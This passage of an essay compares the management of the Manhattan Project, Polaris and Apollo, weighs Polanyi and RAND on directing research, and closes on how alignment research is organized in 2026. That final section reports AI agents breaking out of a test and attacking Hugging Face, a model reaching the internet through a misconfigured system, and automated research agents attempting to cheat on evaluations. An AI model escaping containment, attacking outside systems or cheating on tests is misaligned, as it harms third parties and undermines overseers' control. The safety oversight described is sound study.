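Histories of Groves, Raborn and Webb can help to estimate the 90 percent but not the first column, which determines whether a strong office is a very good sign of success or a nearly worthless one. That column is the hardest to fill because failed programs have fewer admirers and fewer books written about them. The top row also matters to people who want to copy the three programs, because when nearly all successes and most failures share a feature, lacking it is stronger evidence of failure than having it is of success.

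Even a complete count could mislead, because governments tend to give strong offices to the programs they care about most. Suppose 70 percent of high-priority programs succeed and 30 percent of low-priority ones do, with or without a strong office. There are 100 programs of each kind, and 90 of the high-priority ones have a strong office, but only 30 of the low-priority ones do.

| | Succeeded with a strong office | Succeeded with a weak office |
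|---|---|---|
| High priority | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
| Low priority | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| All programs | 72 of 120 (60 percent) | 28 of 80 (35 percent) |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that a strong office nearly doubles the chance of success. Comparing Apollo with ELDO could mislead in the same way, because Apollo had both the stronger office and the higher priority.

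### How much the three programs shared

If one method explains three successes, all three programs should have used it. The Manhattan Project had no PERT and nothing like Apollo's change boards. Polaris left its experts in companies and universities, and Sapolsky found that PERT contributed nothing directly to its technical success. Apollo had the most elaborate procedures, but Brainerd Holmes, who at first ran it directly, had less control over money than Groves. None of these features can be necessary for every crash program, because at least one of the three succeeded without it.

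Schriever, a missile builder, had also rejected the Manhattan Project's organization as a model. Johnson agrees that missiles needed far more detailed planning, because all their parts had to be designed together from the start. Since the Manhattan Project's method was too simple for the next big program, barely a decade later, it is unlikely to suit big programs in general.

The programs did all have someone responsible for the whole system who could make the people building the parts cooperate. Groves had this role in the Manhattan Project, Raborn's office in Polaris and NASA in Apollo. ELDO had nobody in that role, and its rocket failed mostly where one country's part met another's. When the Air Force's scientific advisers drew on the Manhattan Project in 1949, they concluded that some engineers should concentrate on the whole system and that project officers needed more authority. Central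 responsibility for the whole system fits more cases than any other management explanation, but it leaves out most of what admirers of Apollo wanted to copy.

### Other explanations

The three programs also had priority and money. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, argue that some successes of the 1940s and 1950s might not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and had simpler groups of stakeholders to satisfy. They still think some of the old techniques, especially Groves's flexibility under uncertainty, would improve large projects today. Priority probably explains much of the success, since it brought people, materials and patience with overruns. But it cannot explain all of the success, because Atlas had top priority while it was failing.

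The programs may also have succeeded because the science was already known. NASA did not need a discovery to reach the Moon, and Raborn's office deliberately avoided depending on any fundamental advance. But ELDO did not need a discovery either, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already launching satellites when it began, and it still failed. This explanation also doesn't fit the Manhattan Project, which started before anyone knew how much bomb material it would need. Known science makes a program easier to plan and divide, but that helps only if someone plans it well.

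The third candidate is a goal whose achievement would be obvious. ELDO had such a goal too, putting a satellite in orbit, but its members kept changing which orbit they wanted and why. A clear goal helped NASA's managers refuse distractions and let Congress see what it was paying for. It also makes a program's success easier to recognize afterward, which may be one reason people choose Apollo as a model over programs with vaguer aims.

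### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the management explanation have a good reply to much of this. Management could be necessary for success without guaranteeing it, so many failed projects could have had it too, just as many cars that won't start have fuel. On this view, money, priority and a clear goal gave NASA the chance to reach the Moon, and its management enabled it to succeed.

A program that succeeded without the supposed necessity would refute this version of the claim, but strong offices that failed, such as the Shuttle's, do not. For most of the famous techniques, at least one of the three programs is already such a counterexample. The need for someone responsible for the whole has held up better, but it applies mainly to products whose parts are built by many organizations and have to work together the first time. ESRO's members could let scientists at dozens of institutes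 design their own instruments, as long as its engineers controlled how the instruments fitted into the satellite.

Europe's governments seem to have reached a similar view after the loss of the Ariane 5 in 2002. In May 2003 they kept most of the national shares of the work but made one company, EADS, responsible for producing the whole rocket. The first rocket produced under this arrangement flew successfully in March 2006. One flight is little evidence, but the governments had changed only who was responsible for the whole rocket and had left the work almost as scattered as before.

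## Do these methods suit research?

A government can make one company responsible for a whole rocket because everybody involved knows what the main parts of a rocket are. At the start of a research problem, nobody may know what the parts are, so a manager who divides up the work in advance can easily divide it wrongly. But the Manhattan Project and other wartime programs did a great deal of research under central direction, and much of it succeeded, which is evidence against concluding, as some people do, that research should have no central director.

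### Polanyi's case against central direction

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, made the classic argument against directing research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He argued that scientists who choose their own problems coordinate without anyone in charge, by adjusting what they do next to what others have published. He contrasted them with people shelling peas, who would shell just as many if they were separated. Scientists cut off from one another would each work through the problems they could already see and then run out of good ones.

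Polanyi compared this to a group of people who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Sharing out the pieces would be useless. If ten helpers each took 100 random pieces from a 1,000-piece puzzle, about nine in ten pairs of adjoining pieces would be split between helpers and could not be joined. The helpers do much better if they all work on the puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece fitted shows the rest what they can try next. If one person gave all the orders, the helpers would stop acting on what they noticed themselves, and the group would do no better than the person in charge.

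The scheme also needs somebody to judge quality. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge the fields next to his own. Polanyi thought these overlapping judgments produced common standards from astronomy to medicine, and that public money would go to the right places if it followed them.

Polanyi's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. In 1945 the British body that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the Society had no money to give and could not appoint anyone, so its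 failure is weak evidence of what a manager with Groves's authority could have done.

Another of Polanyi's examples supports only half of his case. In January 1945 a BBC program asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later, turning mass into energy as the theory predicts. Einstein could not have foreseen this forty years earlier, so no official could have ordered the theory for the sake of the bomb. But at the time of the broadcast, the Manhattan Project already had tens of thousands of people working on a bomb under central direction.

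Polanyi accepted that scientists might willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and he excluded from his argument the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. He also opposed central planning in general and belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, a group that defended free markets. His argument is strongest for academic science, where researchers publish what they find and can agree on whether it is right. Where experts disagree about that, adjusting to other people's results is slower, because nobody is sure which results to trust.

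### Specifying too early

The economists at RAND were studying the work that Polanyi set aside. Klein contrasted a bridge with a fighter plane. Engineers can survey the site of a bridge and calculate the traffic and stresses, and they rarely have to redesign it during construction. Developers of a fighter have to find out what is possible as they go, even when they need no scientific discoveries. RAND examined a dozen American programs to develop airborne radar, nearly all based on principles that engineers knew well by 1945. In ten of the twelve, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

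Klein concluded that managers should not specify a whole system tightly at the outset. A guidance system that planners expect to weigh 300 pounds may turn out to weigh 1,200, and then the rest of the missile has to change. Holding engineers to the original specifications also wastes effort, because they work to hit one exact combination of thrust, weight and fuel economy when they could have put that effort into a much better engine. Klein admitted that he could not prove this to a skeptic. In about fifty case studies, he found that developers in almost all the outstanding programs had started with "a very loose definition" of the system and tested hardware early. He did not say how many of the poor programs had done the same, so his sample has the same weakness as the histories of Apollo.

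He had better evidence that it helps to wait before fixing details. His group collected 35 estimates, made at different stages of development, of when eight missiles would be ready. In seven of the eight programs, the errors shrank fairly steadily as the work went on. A manager who fixes every detail on the first day is therefore relying on the least accurate information he will have during the project.

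Scherer objected that the parts still have to fit together. A 12-cubic-foot navigation system won't go into 9 cubic feet of airframe. Suppose also that a missile is allowed to miss its target by up to a mile, and the makers of four guidance components each allow themselves a mile of error. If the errors are independent, they combine to about two miles, and the missile fails even though every company thinks it has met the requirement. Scherer added that most engineers work better with definite goals.

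Scherer and Klein disagreed less than it seemed, and mostly about how much of a project is research and how much is development. Scherer agreed that nobody should constrain a radically new compressor until tests have shown that the idea is sound. After that, he said, engineers have to settle the air intake, the mountings and many other details, which usually costs much more than proving the idea. Klein accepted that projects reach this stage, but complained that Scherer seemed to call everything before it research.

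### How control replaced trial and error

Modern project management usually starts on Scherer's side of the line. The standard method is to define the mission and the system first, then work in phases and decide after each one whether to continue. Textbooks often trace it to the Manhattan Project and the early missile programs. Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that those programs worked quite differently, because they began with goals that nobody yet knew how to reach and had to find a way by trying several approaches in parallel and by trial and error. Lloyd (2013), in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which Lenfle and Loch recall that experienced project managers reacted with distaste when the two told them how the Manhattan Project had really been run.

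Lenfle and Loch date the change to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's reforms at the Defense Department emphasized control. The department and NASA wrote the new approach into their codes, and the Project Management Institute, a professional body, taught it to a generation of managers. As a result, they argue, project managers mostly carry out moderately novel projects that other people have already defined.

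The dates fit the history of Apollo, but fashion is only part of the explanation. The Air Force had already tightened control because its missiles kept failing. Trial and error works well when little is lost in a failed trial. At Los Alamos, physicists could test implosion with ordinary metals in place of plutonium, so a disappointing shot used up some explosives and a few days. An Atlas failure destroyed a whole missile, and a failure in a crewed Apollo spacecraft could kill three people. How much control a program needs depends as much on what would be lost in a failed trial as on how uncertain the work is.

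### Directing the goal and leaving the method open

A research director can decide only which problem people should solve and how urgently, or can also decide how they should solve it. Polanyi's jigsaw is a stronger argument against directing methods than against directing goals. Someone has to choose the puzzle, and helpers who can see one another's work could coordinate just as well on a puzzle chosen for them.

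Los Alamos roughly fits this distinction. Groves set the goal and the pace, and Oppenheimer's scientists decided among themselves which experiments to do. Groves did control methods outside the laboratory, where he and his committee decided which kinds of plant to build. But he could do that because several groups had already produced results to compare.

Much of the early research was done before Groves took charge. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and the committee that preceded it had paid for work on fission since 1940. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the OSRD wrote over 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth $19 million, and handed them to the Army on 1 May 1943, when the basic science was established. That slightly overstates how settled the science was. Measurements ruled out the plutonium gun a year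 later, and the scientists who then had to make implosion work were doing research under the strongest authority that any of the three programs had.

#### A middle way

OSRD is a better example of central direction over many kinds of research than the Manhattan Project is. Bush took the idea to Roosevelt in June 1940 as a one-page proposal. The agency eventually had 1,500 people and spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. It ran few laboratories of its own, and universities and companies did the work.

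The Office of Scientific Research and Development set its priorities centrally, but many of the ideas came from its divisions and from laboratories. Specialists in each division met military officers, wrote proposals and sent them to a committee that voted every week, and Bush made the final decision. He insisted that projects help win the war then under way, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. On the medical side, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty committees of medical researchers graded them.

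OSRD's administrators deliberately left the method to the researchers. A typical contract stated the problem in general terms and required a final report by a certain date. Bush called this "giving a man his head" after agreeing on the objective with him. Contracts often ran for only six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. Researchers usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

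How much OSRD concentrated the work depended on the problem:

| Program | State of the problem | Organization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Principles known, equipment crude at very high frequencies | Mostly one laboratory at MIT, with nearly 4,000 people at its peak | Work on over 100 radar systems |
| Fission | Several possible routes to a bomb, none proven | Many contractors, all routes at once | Passed to the Army in 1943 |
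| Penicillin | Drug known, but nobody could make enough | Companies improved natural production while twelve organizations tried to synthesize it | Natural production succeeded; synthesis stopped |
| Malaria | Main drug cut off by the war | Companies and universities across the country tested 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people | The Army used atabrine, an existing drug; chloroquine came too late for the war |

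When the radar laboratory grew very large, OSRD's research committee rejected a proposal to divide it among several universities because that would have made the work less efficient. The parts of a radar set affect one another, so the people designing them needed to talk constantly. Chemists testing different malaria drugs have much less need to work together. In the malaria program, the center mainly kept a shared catalog of compounds. Companies feared losing trade secrets, so the center let them submit compounds in confidence. More than 100 companies and institutions contributed.

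Pursuing several approaches can also discourage investment in one of them, a drawback the RAND arithmetic leaves out. Companies were reportedly slow to build plants for natural penicillin because a synthetic version might have made the plants worthless. Monthly penicillin output still rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

OSRD had advantages that few research agencies can expect. Money was practically unlimited, and the war made scientists willing to drop their own work. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists were already involved. They could also draw on prewar science, and Conant thought a crisis was the wrong time to start basic research. Bush warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime. Gross and Sampat add that much of the history comes from insiders who had policies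 to promote, and no comparable agency tried a different approach at the same time. OSRD therefore shows that a government can direct goals without directing methods, but not how much better that works than the alternatives.

### A practitioner's view

Richard Kershner spent years developing missiles at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which began under OSRD. In the 1981 essay *The Arcane Art of Research and Development Management*, he advised managers to give each engineer a complete piece of the system, with inputs and outputs that everyone could specify and as few connections to the rest as possible. Oppenheimer had made a similar change in 1944, when he regrouped his scientists by part of the bomb.

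Kershner also wanted one person to be responsible for a piece from design through testing to use. The aircraft industry usually had one set of engineers design a part and another test it, so when a test failed, nobody felt responsible for finding out why. A senior engineer on loan to Kershner's laboratory was once astonished to see a machinist in the workshop making something the engineer had designed. He had never seen that before, and said he would have to be more careful.

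Kershner's warning about assignments bears on the choice between directing goals and directing methods, because a manager can choose a method without meaning to. The Terrier missile had an unreliable mechanical timer, and Kershner asked the contractor whether an electronic one was feasible. The contractor said no, and Kershner traced the answer to a junior engineer just out of college, who had decided it was unfeasible because he knew nothing about electronics.

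Kershner distrusted detailed schedules for research. Like Sapolsky, he thought people exaggerated PERT's part in Polaris, and he cited the program's technical director, Levering Smith, in support. He also argued that such methods do harm, because an engineer who has eight weeks for a task will take eight weeks, even if he finds a way to do it in an afternoon. The time he might have saved then can't go to tasks that take longer than expected.

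Some of Kershner's best stories would have alarmed George Low. In one, a switch on a Terrier test vehicle would not close because nothing pushed its button far enough. Moving the switch would have taken three weeks, so somebody put a drop of solder on the button, which took about 20 seconds. This was sensible for an uncrewed test vehicle, but on an Apollo spacecraft in 1967 it would have been one more alteration that the records might not show. Kershner was describing development rather than basic research, and he called it a "questionable assumption" that his successes were due to his management. His essay is useful mainly for its account of how supervision can go wrong.

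### Measurements of team size

Researchers have more recently tried to measure how organization affects discovery. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The study looked at whether later work built on a paper alone or also on its predecessors.

AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* sets out the formula. For any paper, nᵢ is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is:

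(nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

If 50 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 30 cite only its references, the score is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3. A score of 1 means that every later work cites the paper and none of its references, and a score of −1 means that every later work cites both.

Small teams scored higher for disruption. The typical score fell by about 70 percentile points between papers with one author and papers with fifty. Wu and colleagues also followed individuals and found that the same person tended to produce less disruptive work in a larger team, so the difference is less likely to be explained just by small teams attracting more original people. James Evans argued in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should back many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", as a venture capitalist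 would, and accept that most would fail.

This seems to conflict with Polanyi's account, in which helpers succeed because they can all see one another's work. Both could be right if researchers choose their problems separately but share their results. Groups in constant touch may settle on the same ideas and fail together, which was also the danger with the RAND economists' parallel approaches.

#### Weaknesses of the measure

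The score depends partly on citation habits. If later authors write longer reference lists, some of them will also cite the paper's predecessors. If 20 of the 50 works in the example do so, the score falls from 0.3 to (30 − 40) / 100 = −0.1, though the paper has not changed. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalyzed the relationship between team size and the score in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), allowing for the growth in reference lists. They found that the disadvantage of larger teams was very small overall, and that among teams of eight or more, larger teams scored higher. The broad idea that small and large teams do different work may still be right, but the size of the effect is in serious doubt.

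Important work can also get a low disruption score. In 1995 a team at MIT reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier. The paper scores among the least disruptive because people who cite it usually cite the older theory too, yet the team's leader shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Crash programs typically attempt this kind of work, achieving something already known to be possible. Large teams may also gather around problems that are already well defined, in which case the problem determines the size of the team rather than the reverse. Jason Owen-Smith, who helped to devise the measure, told The Scientist that science needs both large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small ones to take risks.

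### Funding people or projects

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied how closely a funder should control the researchers it pays. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, chooses biomedical scientists and supports them for five years at a time. It lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly paid for specific projects that applicants had to plan in advance, and its review cycles were shorter.

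The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointees and measured how each group's output changed over time. The appointees published 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

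The Institute picks scientists for their promise, and its committees may have seen signs of promise that don't appear in publication records. It also gives them more money and a famous name, which may attract citations and talented students. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of freedom. A 2013 laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso used random assignment to test one part of the explanation. Students ran a simulated lemonade stand. Those whose pay depended only on profits in the second half explored more, and found the best location more often, than those who earned a share of profits throughout. The task is very different from biological research, but the result supports the idea that tolerating early failure encourages exploration.

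OSRD did nearly the opposite, with six-month contracts that it could let lapse. Which policy is better depends on how much time is available. A scientist with five secure years can spend two of them on work that leads nowhere, but in 1943 a laboratory with a promising radar set did not have two years to spare.

### What helps before there is a design, and what helps after

The evidence about the early stage of a problem comes mostly from analogies, case studies and disputed statistics, so the judgments in the middle column are less certain than those in the right column.

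| Feature | Before the problem is well defined | Once a design exists |
|---|---|---|
| One head who sets goals and priorities | Helps if people can recognize progress toward the goal | Helps |
| One head who chooses methods | Usually harms, unless there are results to compare | Helps settle disputes |
| Talent in one place | Helps when the parts of the problem affect one another | Less important, since companies can build to a specification |
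| Systems engineering | Helps people notice connections, but they cannot yet define the interfaces | Essential when many organizations build the parts |
| Detailed schedules | Little use | Some use for planning |
| Configuration control | Harms, except for keeping records | Essential when failure is expensive |
| Several approaches at once | Helps most | Mainly insurance |

Authority over goals transfers best to research, but it depends on someone being able to recognize progress. Bush could tell whether a radar set found aircraft, and Groves could weigh uranium. When nobody can recognize progress, a central head has no sound basis for moving money between groups, and people may work toward whatever the head happens to measure. The Royal Society's committees had that trouble in 1945, because no one could say what a balanced development of science would look like.

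Record-keeping is useful early in research, before a change board is worth having. Researchers who note exactly what they did can repeat their work or find out why it failed, and keeping notes doesn't require them to ask permission before changing an experiment. Kershner's objection was to reports that people write for their supervisors, which take time from useful work.

Managers also have to judge when to move from one column to the other, and a project seldom moves all at once. In the summer of 1944 the uranium gun was close to a finished weapon, so Captain Parsons's engineers could work to a fairly fixed design. At the same laboratory, under the same director, the designers of the implosion bomb did not yet know whether it would work.

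## How alignment research is organized in 2026

Competing companies, a few government institutes, and dozens of nonprofits and university groups do alignment research, and each sets its own program. Nobody directs the whole field as Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. Some features of the historical programs exist inside individual companies, and a few of these features grew stronger during 2026.

### Who does the work

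The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have teams that study how to make them safe. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among the nonprofits, METR measures how much models can do without human help, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted.

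Nobody keeps an official register of these people. An unofficial count from September 2025 arrived at about 620 people working on technical AI safety, or the equivalent in full-time jobs. Its compiler searched the web for organizations and estimated the staff of each from its website. The same person had estimated 300 for 2022. The count showed growth of about 21 percent a year, which would bring the total to about 750 by September 2026. Grouping its entries by type of employer gives roughly these shares:

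| Employer | People in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15 percent |
| Universities | 130 | 21 percent |
| Government | 50 | 8 percent |
| Nonprofits, small companies and training programs | 350 | 56 percent |

These figures are rough. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment because it also includes protecting models from hackers and testing them for dangerous abilities. The count lists one nonprofit twice and leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do not call their work AI safety.

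The first row is almost certainly too low. The count includes 15 people at OpenAI, which then had about 3,000 employees, and 30 at Google DeepMind, though one reader put its safety team above 40. Many engineers at these companies also work on safety as part of another job. If the true company figure were three times as high, the companies' share would be about a third. The share is therefore probably between a seventh and a third. The uncertainty is in the company headcounts, which the companies themselves know.

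#### Money

The American institute has a budget of about $15 million a year, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Britain spends something like 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. The American economy is about eight times larger, which implies a British budget of a little over $90 million. In July 2025 the British institute also announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business among the contributors.

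Many of the independent groups depend on private donations, and much of that money comes from the AI industry. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) lists employees of the leading AI companies and OpenAI's foundation as funders. Chen suspects that two other big donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth in AI. He asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and one person he consulted would have guessed more than 10 percent.

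Such a crash would cut funding for the outside groups and the companies' own safety teams at the same time. This funding also creates a milder version of the conflict of interest that led the Air Force to bar Ramo-Wooldridge from building missile hardware, because many of the people who judge AI companies depend on donors who grow richer when those companies do well.

### Authority

A company has the authority to direct this work internally, and OpenAI used that authority several times in 2026. In July, a large group of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its safeguards.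 The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

In September another model gained limited internet access through a badly configured system, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after barring internet access during such training, as Jaspreet Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That autumn it also canceled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In each case the company's leaders made the decision without needing approval from any outside office.

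A chief executive with this power still differs from Groves, who ran only the bomb project. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems that their safety teams study, so their leaders lose revenue and fall behind competitors if they pause. These leaders are more like Webb, who had to weigh Apollo against the rest of NASA.

They also cannot stop anyone else. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position and proposed that Anthropic hold back its own next top models until the end of the year, a decision only Anthropic could make. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

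OpenAI has asked for someone to set common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements because no company, industry or government could manage alone. Around the end of November, OpenAI also proposed that all developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds before building more capable systems, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written partly by AI, notes that the company left open where the first threshold would be and how developers would pass it.

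#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

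Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has no background in technology. Three other officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, lead the force with him. According to the announcement, published in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and the public, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff.

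The force has some of Groves's advantages, chiefly a short reporting line to the President. But Groves also built plants and hired contractors. Trump's announcement mentions no research budget and no power over the companies' laboratories, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not be a research laboratory. Its first duty is to keep America in the lead. A few days before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

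Alignment is on the force's agenda. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). It also told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's member, to set up a way for companies to report incidents. Like Webb's scouts at NASA, a reporting system would let one office see failures across all the companies, which nobody can do now.

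### Talent

The British institute was the largest employer in the 2025 count, with 50 technical staff, while the average organization had about nine. Some of the best-known researchers have since moved to new companies. Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) cites a count of 29 new research companies in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Most have aims other than alignment, but one of the best funded, Safe Superintelligence, says it will keep safety ahead of its models' abilities. It has raised about $8 billion, more than 500 times the American institute's yearly budget.

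By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, more than three times the number employed in the 2025 count, even though many of the programs take fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Yet *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Both can be true if the shortage is of experienced people who can choose a problem and supervise others. Los Alamos, by contrast, found senior scientists easier to recruit than junior ones.

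#### Automated researchers

Anthropic is trying to relieve the shortage by using its AI model, Claude, to do the research. In a study published in August 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in small models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), revealing private information, and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing what the user wanted).

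Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe how it worked:

1. Four agents survey the published research on one failure.
2. Five more agents work on it in parallel. Each proposes a training method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring agent reads the computer code and rejects the method if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
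4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it.
5. The score goes on a shared leaderboard, and the agents try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model answers honestly 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterward, the method has closed 30 of the 40 points separating the model from perfect honesty, or 75 percent of the gap. Each failure has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tests has an average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4, so an agent gains little by doing well on two tests and neglecting the third.

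The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. All 28 had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for six human researchers.

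Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, which favors lucky attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so beating the humans there meant little. A fairer test would let the humans work through several rounds too.

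Cost is the stronger argument for using the agents. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although the $4 does not cover the computers that train the models.

The agents did no better starting from a human's idea than from their own, so they may not need a research director for problems of this kind. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because tests for them already existed, and left out harder problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Human judges would score the work on those problems, and they could be wrong without knowing it.

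The agents also cheated sometimes. Anthropic checked about 1,600 records of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4 percent. It caught them partly because the model still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that later models might not.

Automated researchers could change where research talent is concentrated. Anthropic has published the software, so university groups can use the same agents. But Anthropic's most ambitious trial used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only the company had. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours correcting that version and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agents therefore add to the companies' advantage over everyone else in work on unreleased models, where alignment matters most.

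### Control over changes

Most large AI companies have written rules about when a model needs extra protection before they go further with it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

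The companies wrote these policies and can weaken them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. On Apollo, Low's contractors at North American had no power to change his rules, although they could break them.

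Law limits this freedom a little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses risks under California's law on frontier models and the European Union's AI Act. But it covers only models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in use inside the company. The pauses that summer and autumn were about what models might do during training.

#### OpenAI's safety cases

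In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check at that earlier point. Before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the company would need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in Chinese on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

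1. The team responsible for the run writes the case. It covers how the training avoids teaching bad behavior, how the sandbox (a sealed-off computer system) contains the model, and how monitors watch it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review both. They include a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
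4. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

This process is much like a change board, with a written proposal, an outside assessment and named people who decide. Step 5 covers what NASA missed before the Apollo 1 fire, when nobody reclassified the changed test as hazardous.

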